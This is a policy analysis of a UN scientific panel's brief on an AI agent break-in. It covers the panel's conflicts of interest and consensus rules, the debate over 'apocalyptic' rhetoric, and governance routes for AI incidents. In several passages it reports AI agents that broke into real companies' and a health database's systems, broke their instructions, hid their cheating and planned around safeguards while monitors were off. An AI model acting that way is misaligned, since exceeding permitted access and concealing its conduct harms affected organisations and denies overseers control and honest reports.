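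Other scientific bodies disclose their experts' interests to different degrees. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' disclosure forms, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to publish full declarations and set up a standing committee to review them, with rules on when a member must step aside. Such rules could settle, for example, whether Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, should help write about OpenAI, a competitor of her employer.

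They practise the disclosure they ask for, stating in their article that Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and that the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation fund their laboratory. The editors of Tech Policy Press, which published the article, add that they have received a grant from the Omidyar Network. Readers can take these ties into account, but the ties don't make the argument wrong.

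The panel's published procedures answer some of the other complaints. Tucker and colleagues asked whether governments could alter the panel's findings, as they can when they approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. The FAQ rules out any UN review or approval, but governments can still try to influence what the panel studies. Digital Watch reported that China urged the members to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" when the General Assembly appointed them.

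The evidence on the secretariat's independence is more mixed. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the secretariat and the science, because the secretariat sits in the UN's technology office, which has its own policy aims. The July report had a partial firewall, because the panel borrowed three editors from the United Nations University who answered to the panel on content and to the university on administration. But the head of the technology office still coordinates the secretariat, although Oweke says governments had wanted to draw on a wider group of UN agencies.

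### Could the ties have biased the brief?

The panel faulted both OpenAI's security and its training methods. A donor with money in the company would presumably have wanted a milder brief, so the criticism is some evidence that donors did not sway the panel in OpenAI's favor.

A subtler bias could still have helped OpenAI. The company would rather hear that nobody fully understands how training produces unwanted goals than that it left its monitors switched off, and Tucker and colleagues accuse the panel of overemphasizing the first explanation. Salvaggio (2026) makes a related argument about the July report in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. He thinks warnings of human extinction act as free advertising for the industry, which is similar to the charge of hype that Tucker and colleagues made about the break-in.

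The brief criticises a rival of Anthropic, but it gives Anthropic's investors little reason to be pleased. The panel's deeper worry is about current training methods in general, which Anthropic also uses, and Anthropic's models had intruded on real companies too.

A donor might also have backed AI companies out of concern about catastrophe, hoping that careful people would build the technology first. That donor's influence would push the panel to take loss of control more seriously, regardless of the effect on either company's reputation.

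But the panel could lean that way without any influence from donors. Yoshua Bengio, its co-chair, is also co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer kinds of AI. The panel discloses this in *Panel Members*. If governments accept that present training methods are at fault, research like LawZero's becomes more important and probably easier to fund. Salvaggio thinks Bengio's outlook shaped even the panel's definition of AI. Tucker and colleagues do not doubt anyone's integrity, but they point out that the July report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. People who have spent years on a problem tend to think it important, and this seems a likelier source of bias than the donors.

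The bias would also be limited, because readers can check the facts of the break-in against the accounts by OpenAI and METR. The panel had more freedom in choosing the case and in deciding how much weight to give training, security and liability. The members' declarations and an explanation of why the panel chose this incident first would help readers judge those decisions.

The panel's dependence on OpenAI for evidence deserves at least as much attention as its dependence on donors, because no donor had comparable control over what the panel could learn. In July Tucker and colleagues noted that the panel warned against letting developers assess their own systems but then relied heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do. The brief has the same problem, since OpenAI supplied much of the evidence and its agreement with METR kept questions about the company's conduct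 out of METR's investigation.

The complaint about opacity is fair, and the panel could address much of it by publishing documents it presumably already has. Ties to donors are not enough evidence that donors influenced the brief.

### How 40 members agree on a text

The resolution that created the panel did not say how it should reach decisions. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments sets the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. The AI panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work out such rules themselves. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution.

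The members had about three months to produce the July report. They met in person once, for three days, and held more than 60 meetings online. The panel describes the report as "a broad consensus among its members" and says that no member is expected to endorse every point.

This wording lets 40 people from different fields sign one document, but readers can't tell whether one member or 15 disliked a particular passage. Tucker and colleagues complain that the July report smooths over disagreement in this way, even though recording disagreement is part of the panel's mandate. They want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, explain how it treats minority views and keep public records of its deliberations.

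In the brief, the panel reports that some experts think human extinction is plausible while others dismiss it. That sentence is about experts in general, so readers cannot learn from it where the panel's 40 members stand, including whether Bengio and Barral agree about extinction.

Signed dissents, like those judges write, would fix this, but a government that disliked a finding could then quote the two members who rejected it and ignore the other 38. Tucker and colleagues also suggest the milder remedy of stating how strong the evidence is for each claim. The IPCC does this with a fixed scale, on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The AI panel could not estimate the probability of extinction, but it could distinguish what the agents' records show from its explanation of why they acted that way, which deserves less confidence.

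Thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, according to Oweke. The panel wrote this one quickly and released it unedited. The IPCC's reports take six or seven years, partly because so many people review the drafts. A brief on the break-in that took even one year would have missed the second Global Dialogue, so some loss of scrutiny was probably worth accepting. But because fewer outsiders could object before publication, the missing information about members' interests and disagreements is more of a problem.

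### The warning against "apocalyptic" rhetoric

The story about the panel's tone came from the news agency AFP's report on an event in New York on 21 September, the day the brief came out. New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026), which carries the full text, attributes the warning to "several experts" on the panel and quotes three: Barral and the two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa. None of the three uses the word "apocalyptic" in the quoted remarks, which they made at the event. The panel as a body issued no such warning there.

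Barral was answering a question from AFP about recent public statements, particularly those of Jacob Coxon, a former employee of Anthropic and OpenAI. Earlier that month Coxon had claimed that people who build AI think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". AFP also mentioned an engineer who left Barral's company in July and said it might be too late to avoid that outcome. Barral replied that scientists should work out what they know and don't know, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful".

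Frontier AI companies can benefit from either a calm public or an alarmed one. Some readers will discount what Barral said because of the first incentive. A week later, experts and former government evaluators pointed to the second, telling the Associated Press that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be using their warnings to win public favour and set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Knowing who employs a speaker therefore isn't enough to judge whether the speaker is right. Barral advised separating knowledge from guesswork, which the panel also tried to do in the brief when it declined to give a probability of disaster.

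Ressa objected instead that people had long treated AI risk either as killer robots and the end of everything or as something that "doesn't really matter", when the truth was more nuanced. Much of the July report is about harms between those extremes, such as deepfake sexual abuse and chatbots linked to users' deaths. At the report's launch, she warned that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

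Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", which experts still dispute. He warned that anyone who shouts about the risks can expect somebody else to shout just as loudly. He wanted a rational worldwide discussion of both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks.

In substance, this fits his other warnings. In July he said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, without estimating how likely that harm is. His argument to the Security Council on 23 September also began from uncertainty. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that he pointed out to the Council that AI companies themselves admit the risk of catastrophe.

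Bengio's tone is harder to reconcile with his warning against shouting. Less than a week before the warning, AFP quoted him as saying "We're losing control", and two days after it he told the Council that it faced an unprecedented threat. The gap between him and Coxon is also smaller than the story suggests. Both think AI could cause a catastrophe, and Coxon, at least as AFP quoted him, also said "could". Coxon gave a date for the danger and cited what developers believe, whereas Bengio relies mainly on experiments and incidents. Bengio and Barral probably differ more in how urgently they want governments to act. He proposed a list of new laws to the Council, while in her quoted remarks she asked only for investment in science.

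The moderate tone was not new. In February, just after the General Assembly appointed the panel, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "less hype, less fear" about AI, as Arab News' *UN panel aims for ‘human control’ of AI* (2026) reported. The panel's press release on 21 September sounded less moderate, describing safeguards as "unravelling".

Some newspapers made the disagreement look larger than it was. Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026) ran AFP's story under a headline that attributed the warning to the whole panel. In China, Global Times' *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* (2026) said that UN experts had "refuted" AI doomsday theories, although the article reports only that they found such talk unhelpful. It then quoted Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who put the chance that the world would end in 2030 at 0%, though Barral, Ressa and Bengio had said nothing similar.

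## Acting through the UN, small groups or a US–China deal

Governments that accept the danger of losing control of AI still disagree about where to act on it. According to the Center on International Cooperation, they worked at three levels at once during high-level week: the UN's own processes, coalitions of like-minded states, and a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents. None of these has yet produced a binding rule for companies or governments.

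The three approaches would also protect different people. Suppose an AI agent being tested by a company in California breaks into a Nairobi hospital's network, and staff cannot open patient records for a day. The hospital needs to know whose agent it was, what it did and who will pay for the damage.

The June 2026 break-in at Australia's health database, which the prime minister disclosed about three months later, was a milder case. The OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), but OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

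### Guterres's proposal for a UN framework

UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the General Assembly on 22 September that states should work towards a multilateral AI risk management framework backed by independent oversight, Xinhua reported. "The danger is technology without accountability," he said.

A risk management framework is usually a procedure for finding and measuring risks, deciding how to reduce them and checking the results. NIST, the American standards agency, published a voluntary one for AI in 2023, and a UN version could also be voluntary. Independent oversight is the more ambitious half of the proposal, but in the reported parts of his speech, Guterres did not specify who the overseers would be, what they could demand or what would happen to a country that turned them away.

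The panel could not do this job under its present mandate, so states would have to create a new body or enlarge an old one. The obvious model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed such an agency in December 1953, and it was established in 1957. Inspecting AI is probably harder, because an inspector would have to pick out one dangerous training run from many ordinary ones in the same data centre, whereas nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium at known sites.

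The UN's main advantage is that nearly every country is already a member. A UN framework could cover both a company in California and a hospital in Nairobi, whether or not Kenya was another country's ally or customer. But the United States rejects international control of AI, and China has not offered to open its models to foreign inspectors. The General Assembly could adopt a framework over their objections, but it would not bind them, and either country could veto a binding one in the Security Council.

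The timetable is slow too. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will decide whether to pursue the proposal. The next Global Dialogue meets in May 2027, and the review of the Global Digital Compact comes in the General Assembly session that begins that September. Unless states open special negotiations, they are unlikely to agree on a text before 2028.

Governments moved much faster after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. By 26 September, they had adopted an International Atomic Energy Agency convention that obliges a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across borders. It took effect a month later. The convention was short and dealt only with notification. A UN agreement on AI incidents could be just as narrow, and would probably win more support than a full framework with overseers. But Chernobyl frightened governments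 on both sides of the Cold War, and no AI incident has frightened governments nearly as much.

### The coalition around Norway, Finland and Canada

On 21 September, the day the brief came out, 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint appeal. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, and the appeal was still open to more. Just over half of the original 20 are European. The others include Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the Finnish list. The signatories mention AI systems that got around testing safeguards and into real-world systems, but they don't mention the panel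 or the brief.

The group formed partly by text message, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a Wall Street Journal article (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026). Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Canada's, Mark Carney, who replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." The article compares the leaders' effort to the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

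The appeal calls on companies for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to judge the risks. It calls on governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents, and on UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". States might agree, for example, to meet as soon as any model can break into well-defended networks unaided, even if none has yet done so.

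This is softer than the "binding safety measures" that Roytburg reported. Only a government can make testing mandatory, and the leaders do not promise to pass a law requiring it. UN members are asked only to "explore" an institution. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, responded for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. He welcomed the leaders' calls but said the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions".

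The coalition's members want UN states to build the new institution, so the coalition is not really a rival to the UN. Starting small lets members act before other states agree. They could begin sharing incident reports with one another next month without anyone's permission. Some members also have people who can test models. Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission helped found an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024.

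But none of the signatory countries is home to a company that makes the most capable models, so their leverage is over sales. If they jointly refused to let a model onto their markets until independent evaluators had tested it, American companies would lose access to most of Europe and several other rich countries. The companies might try to make them back down by withholding products that European firms already depended on. Trump has also threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies.

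### Britain's G20 presidency

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to act as an honest broker for a global AI agreement, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It includes the United States and China, the two members the leaders' coalition most needs, and is small enough for a real negotiation.

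Burnham cited a precedent in *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026): "When the global financial crisis hit, the UK brought together the world's leading economies." At the London summit of April 2009, G20 leaders set up the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators. Its standards have no legal force. Members write them into their own laws and review one another's progress.

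Carney chaired that board from 2011 to 2018 and now proposes a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints for AI, Zeff and colleagues report. The name suggests he has the older board in mind. An AI version could agree on common tests for dangerous capabilities and a list of facts that developers must disclose, then leave each country to enforce them. This should be easier for Washington to accept than a UN inspectorate, because American officials would still police American companies. But Washington might still reject it, given Michael Kratsios's warning about dialogue that drifts towards global governance.

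The financial comparison also makes AI diplomacy look more promising than it is. By April 2009 the crisis had already cost every G20 member a great deal of money, and governments accepted that banks were dangerous. Britain is now asking governments to pay for precautions against AI before most of them have suffered any loss from it.

Britain's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models, and could help other countries run the same tests and compare results. It is much less clear what the government would ask of G20 members. In November Victoria Collins, an opposition MP, asked whether its priorities would include the security of AI models, AI-assisted cyberattacks and the protection of critical infrastructure. The minister did not confirm any of the three. He replied, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that Britain would put AI "at the heart of our G20 Presidency"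 and give full details after December's G20 summit in Miami.

G20 leaders will meet in Manchester in November 2027, 14 months after the brief, though officials could begin joint testing earlier. A G20 declaration, like the General Assembly's consensus texts, needs every member's agreement and is not binding.

China may also doubt that Britain would be a neutral broker. The press release in which Burnham called for closer cooperation on AI also announced a defence partnership on AI with the United States and the first firing of an American torpedo from a British undersea drone. It might help a little that Britain did not sign the September appeal, since neither the United States nor China signed it.

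### What the United States and China agreed

President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then published short accounts of what he and Trump had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and the Chinese account. In them, the two governments commit to a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents.

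The two governments describe the dialogue slightly differently. The White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says the next exchange will take place "by" November. China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and says "in" November. The difference in names is cosmetic if "super intelligence" is only Trump's new name for AI. But if American officials come to use the term only for the most advanced systems, they could decide that the arrangement doesn't cover a break-in by an ordinary commercial agent, while Chinese officials would still expect a call.

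Neither passage defines an incident, specifies what the two sides must tell each other or how quickly, or identifies the offices at either end of the channel. Neither mentions a penalty for failing to share information. The documents are a fact sheet and a diplomatic summary, so the arrangement is a political promise with no sign of legal force. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, described the one-page Chinese statement as "light on details". By contrast, the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications between their armed forces.

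Haste may explain some of this. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials from the two countries had discussed early warnings about AI in New York shortly before the visit. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side said that time had been very short and that the two countries would work on specifics in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster.

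Yuyuan Tantian said the two sides still had to agree on what makes a risk major and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They also had to decide which incidents to report, by what deadline and with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report. It also said more countries should have a voice. For a Chinese state outlet, it was surprisingly frank about enforcement, saying the mechanism could not remain an oral promise.

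On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue so far. He wanted it to cover how each country tests advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement in charge of important decisions. He also described a direct line for promptly warning the other government of a serious incident, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not mention testing or human judgement. Bessent did not commit to slowing AI development, and warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide" (ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)).

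Newspapers have compared the channel to the nuclear hotline between Washington and Moscow. The 1963 hotline agreement was far more specific, covering details such as the teletype machines and the cable route. In 1971 the two governments also agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued that the United States and China still lack shared criteria of this kind. Without them, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

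The risk of such a mistake is also the best reason to expect some honest reporting. If an American company's agent got into a Chinese power station's systems, Chinese officials might well suspect American intelligence. A quick call explaining that a test had gone wrong could prevent retaliation, provided they believed it. Governments have much less incentive to report an incident that affects only their own country. OpenAI's agents attacked OpenAI itself and Hugging Face, an American company, and telling Beijing would have revealed how capable the agents were and how poorly OpenAI had contained them. If reporting depends on self-interest, the other side may therefore not hear about the incidents it could learn the most from.

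The arrangement involves little verification. Neither government can check whether the other has reported everything, though a country that finds a foreign AI agent in its own systems would know if the other government hadn't warned it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, EconoTimes reports. He thought distrust could hinder even that.

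There has been little visible progress since September. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. She referred the question to the responsible department, according to Beijing Daily. As of 17 November the two governments had not announced a separate date. Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen that week and again in Miami in December, which would make four meetings in a year, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). On 24 November an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. Abiri wanted it to turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the dialogue took place or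 that the channel is working.

### The hospital in Nairobi

If the break-in happened tomorrow, the hospital would have more duties to report it than the company would. Kenyan law gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the country's data protection commissioner about a serious breach of personal data. In California, a law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. These incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. If no patient came to harm, the company might have nothing to report. If a patient did, the company would have to report to officials in California, not Kenya.

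The table shows how this might change if each route developed roughly as its supporters hope.

| Route | Who would tell Kenya | Who could require a remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | The company, if it chose to | A court, if the hospital sued |
| UN framework | The US government, directly or through a UN body | Nobody at the UN, unless states gave the overseers that power |
| Leaders' coalition | Another member, if it found out first | Members, by keeping the company's products off their markets |
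| G20 agreement | American regulators, if the disclosure rules covered non-members | American regulators |
| US–China channel | Nobody | Nobody |

Kenya signed the September appeal, so the coalition would help it warn others. If the hospital's security staff recorded how the agent got in, hospitals in Oslo and Singapore could fix the same vulnerability within hours. But the information Kenya itself needs is in California, and the United States is not a member of the coalition.

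The US–China channel would matter only if the hospital were in Shanghai. The company would tell an American agency, which would decide whether the incident was serious enough to pass on to Chinese officials, who would then inform the hospital. China could demand compensation, but the September texts would not oblige the United States to arrange any. The same problem would arise in reverse if a Chinese company's agent were in a hospital in Ohio.

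For now the realistic remedy is a lawsuit. The hospital could sue in Kenya, but if the company had no property there, it would have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment. It could also sue in California from the start, at considerable expense. Either way, the hospital would need to prove which company's agent had done the damage, and it might be unable to do so without the company's records.

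All the international routes therefore depend on someone within one country making the company look for such incidents and report them. OpenAI took about nine days to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face, and until it did, no UN body or hotline could have warned anyone. A domestic duty to monitor tests and report break-ins promptly would improve every row of the table, and the United States could impose one without accepting any international authority over AI. Yuyuan Tantian quotes California state senator Jerry McNerney as saying that his state could move first while cooperation at the federal level remained slow. California's law is already a start, and a small amendment could add foreign victims to those who must be told about an incident.

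The US–China channel could probably start soonest because it needs only two governments, but it leaves out every other country. It might help those countries most by defining a serious incident, since the G20 or the UN could then adopt the definition with some confidence that both powers would accept it. However, Washington and Beijing might count only incidents that threaten their own national security, which would exclude a day-long loss of patient records in Nairobi. The September coalition could guard against this by publishing its own definition first, and Kenya is well placed to ask for one that includes hospitals.

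## Whether the brief influenced the General Assembly

The brief probably had little effect on what governments said or decided during high-level week. Governments had planned most of their statements and decisions before 21 September. Among the national leaders whose remarks the press reported, only Brazil's president is known to have named the panel. The brief could matter more in 2027, when governments hold the UN meetings that the panel's work is meant to inform.

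Governments influenced by the brief might have changed their plans after reading it, cited it, borrowed its wording, shifted their positions or based a decision on it. A large number of speeches about AI is not evidence that any of these happened.

### The 128 speeches

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the general debate, compared with 5 statements four years earlier. The General Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, gave these figures when he closed the debate on 28 September. He said more delegations raised AI than climate change or human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

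His count gives equal weight to every delegation that mentioned AI, whether it spent half its speech on the subject or one sentence, as China did, and whether it feared AI or wanted more of it. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, telling the Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Shettima's speech counts the same as a warning about loss of control, though its message is nearly the opposite.

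The change was also more gradual than the comparison with four years earlier suggests. The 2022 debate took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. National statements covered AI much more in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78*. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, called AI a key topic of the 2024 debate. By 2025, "dozens" of speakers were discussing it, according to International Intrigue's *The 4 spiciest themes at UNGA 2025*.

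The most useful comparison would be with 2025, but nobody appears to have published an exact figure for that year. The 2026 total of 128 delegations would be an increase of 28 if 100 raised AI in 2025, or 88 if 40 did. Even the larger increase would have many possible reasons besides the brief, which came out a day before the debate began.

### Plans made before 21 September

France had planned the Security Council's meeting on AI at least a week before the brief. A French diplomatic source mentioned it on 14 September, according to Lecourrier.vn's *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l’ONU la semaine prochaine* (2026), which already linked the plan to growing worry about the most advanced systems. France's interest in AI also predated the summer's break-in. In April 2025, it worked with Greece and South Korea to organise an informal meeting of Council members on AI, according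 to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called runaway AI an existential threat days before the session opened. The 20 countries published their appeal for control of frontier AI on the same day as the brief, so their leaders must have agreed on the text beforehand. OpenAI also published its proposals for international standards that day.

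Given these dates, the brief could have influenced the General Assembly. Guterres may have known its contents in advance, because his technology envoy heads the office that supports the panel. Delegations that spoke late in the general debate had up to a week to read it.

If the brief was changing speeches, later speakers should have talked more about AI agents and loss of control than first-day speakers did. The speeches that Jahangir and Hendrix quote show no such trend. On 22 September President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey called for a UN convention on AI, which he said was long overdue. Two days later the leaders of Barbados and Bangladesh and South Africa's foreign minister spoke about access to AI and a say in its rules. This small selection leaves out China and the Western AI powers, so it could miss a modest change.

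The brief might also have affected who addressed the Council. A French official confirmed the four briefers on 22 September, the day after the brief came out, so France could in principle have added Yoshua Bengio because of it. But Bengio was an obvious choice anyway, because he had briefed the Council on AI a year earlier, before the panel had any members.

### Who named the panel

Nobody appears to have published a full count of citations. It would require searching all 194 statements and the record of the Council's meeting for the panel's name and the brief's title, in every language that speakers used. The UN posts many of the statements online by country. It also offers machine-made transcripts of meetings but warns that they are not official records, as it does in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Speech-recognition software can easily garble a name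 as long as "Independent International Scientific Panel on AI", so a search should also include shorter phrases such as "scientific panel".

News reports, published texts and Jahangir and Hendrix's article record what 16 speakers in the general debate said about AI. They spoke for the United States, China, the European Union, France, Britain, Brazil and ten other countries. None of them mentions the brief in these passages, and only President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil mentions the panel, when he complains that technology companies are bypassing it.

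At least one speaker named the panel, and probably more did. The 16 speeches are only an eighth of those that raised AI, and most are available here only as excerpts chosen by journalists, who tend to quote striking lines and leave out references to UN bodies. The Democratic Republic of the Congo's prime minister backed the Global Dialogue, and a government that does so may well mention the panel too. But naming the panel would not show that a government had read the brief, because by September the panel was a year old and had already published its July report.

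News reports and Jahangir and Hendrix's article cover remarks at the Council by the four briefers and the representatives of France, China, Britain, the United States, Russia and Pakistan. None of the ten is reported to have named the brief. Bengio mentions neither the brief nor the panel in his speech, which he published. He may have wanted to keep the panel's findings separate from his proposals for new laws, which the panel's mandate would not allow it to make.

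Counting citations also misses people who knew the brief but didn't mention it. Bengio obviously knew it and agreed with much of it, yet he didn't refer to it in his speech. Other speakers may have read it and not said so, especially if they had learned the same facts from OpenAI weeks before.

### "Agents going rogue"

Speakers could also have borrowed from the brief without naming it. The brief and its press release contain some wording and ideas distinctive enough to trace, such as the claim that the traditional model of safeguarding is "unravelling", the three conditions for loss of control, and agents that can plan around safeguards. None of these appears in the reported passages from the general debate or in other speakers' reported remarks to the Council.

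The phrase "loss of control" is too common for its use to prove that the brief influenced the General Assembly. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, already used it as a section heading in January 2025.

The strongest hint of the brief's influence is a phrase Guterres used on 22 September. He told the Assembly that humans were handing more and more power to machines, "with Artificial Intelligence agents going rogue" and lethal autonomous weapons becoming a military reality, Xinhua reported. The panel had described agents that broke their instructions and hid their cheating a day earlier. Global Issues had republished a UN News story on the brief with the subheading "Going rogue".

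But many people had been using the word "rogue" since the summer. Before OpenAI published its full account in August, specialists were arguing in *Scientific American* about whether the word fairly described its agents. The rest of Guterres's sentence is about weapons, which the panel is not allowed to study. He had also been giving similar warnings for a long time. At the Council's debate in September 2025 he said, "Humanity’s fate cannot be left to an algorithm" (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

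Guterres was more likely than almost any other speaker to know about the brief, and it may have encouraged him to mention agents. But he could have written the same phrase after reading a newspaper in July, so it is weak evidence that he drew on the panel.

Language borrowed from the AI industry is easier to identify. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Council that his country took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Employees of AI companies had used the same term, pacing, in their open letter in July. The brief doesn't propose slowing development, so Dar was almost certainly not responding to it.

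### Positions compared with September 2025

The Council also debated AI for about three hours on 24 September 2025, a year before the brief and about ten months before the break-in at Hugging Face. The speeches provide a baseline for judging whether governments later changed their positions.

Much of the alarm predated the brief. According to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*, Bengio told Security Council members that scientists did not know how to guarantee that AI systems would act safely. He also warned about biological weapons, cyberattacks and too much power in a few hands. UN News' *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* (2025) quotes Guterres as saying, "We must act without delay."

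The 2025 meeting covered a much broader subject, though. Many speakers were concerned with military AI, and the Stimson Center noted that some of their worries were about other technologies. In 2026 the Council concentrated on the most capable models. The table compares six governments at the two meetings, using accounts by Klare, CADE and the Stimson Center for 2025. The entry for the United States also includes Trump's speech to the General Assembly.

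| Government | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Totally" rejected centralised control and global governance of AI | "Totally" rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI, and warned against drift towards global governance |
| China | Wanted global consensus and a "people-centered approach" | Wanted the UN as the main channel and a framework with broad support |
| Russia | Said Council work on AI would duplicate work elsewhere | Wanted each state to decide how to keep control, and any dialogue to be between governments and based on consensus |
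| France | Supported Council discussion, in cooperation with other forums | Convened the Council on frontier AI and called for a global mechanism |
| Britain | Stressed resilience and wanted formal measures on military AI | Stressed regulation, company transparency and preventing accidents |
| Pakistan | Warned that autonomous weapons make it easier to use force | Took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, if slowing did not shut other countries out |

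The United States, China and Russia hardly moved.

France, Britain and Pakistan paid more attention to frontier AI than they had a year earlier. France's change came before the brief, since it had planned its meeting by 14 September. Britain had a new prime minister, which may explain its change in emphasis. The brief came early enough that it could have influenced Pakistan, but Dar was responding to calls for a slowdown. By November, Pakistan's envoy was again talking to the Council about nuclear weapons and AI-enabled targeting.

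No government is known to have said that the panel's findings led it to support a measure it had previously opposed, which would be the best evidence that the brief was persuasive. Comparing speeches from the 2025 and 2026 meetings is also an imperfect test, because the first was an open debate on AI in general and the second was a briefing on frontier AI. Ministers speaking on the narrower topic would give different speeches even if their policies had not changed.

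### Decisions since September

News accounts of the Council's meeting do not mention a closing resolution or joint statement. The 20-country appeal does not cite the panel. The United States and China arranged their channel for AI incidents in their own talks, and accounts of those talks do not suggest that the brief played a part.

French diplomats have continued to promote the Council meeting. In October, foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot looked back on it in an article introduced as being about an unprecedented episode at the Council (Puel 2026, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle*). In November, France's ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, reminded the Council that Paris had organised the September session on malicious use of frontier models and possible loss of control over them (Kilani 2026, *La France appelle à un encadrement international renforcé de l’intelligence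 artificielle*). In the reported part of his speech, he mentioned the experts and companies at that session but not the brief.

Guterres mentioned the panel in the Council that month, saying it gives every country the same evidence. This was a general endorsement of the panel and did not commit governments to anything. No resolution or new UN mandate is known so far to be based on the brief's findings.

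This could change soon, because the General Assembly's six main committees do much of their negotiating and drafting between October and December, as Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026) explains. Their texts get little press coverage, so one that cites the brief could go almost unnoticed.

Even a resolution that cited the brief might show little about its influence. In 2001 the Assembly agreed that "takes note of", a standard phrase in its resolutions, expresses neither approval nor disapproval. A resolution that took note of the brief would therefore show only that delegates knew it existed. A resolution that adopted the panel's definition of loss of control, or asked states to report the kinds of incident the brief describes, would show that the brief had influenced what governments agreed.

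### Other reasons for the attention to AI

The break-in is the main rival explanation. It had been public since July, so governments had two months to think about rogue agents before they could read the brief. France's choice of speakers also points to the incident, because Sam Altman and Clément Delangue run the two companies involved.

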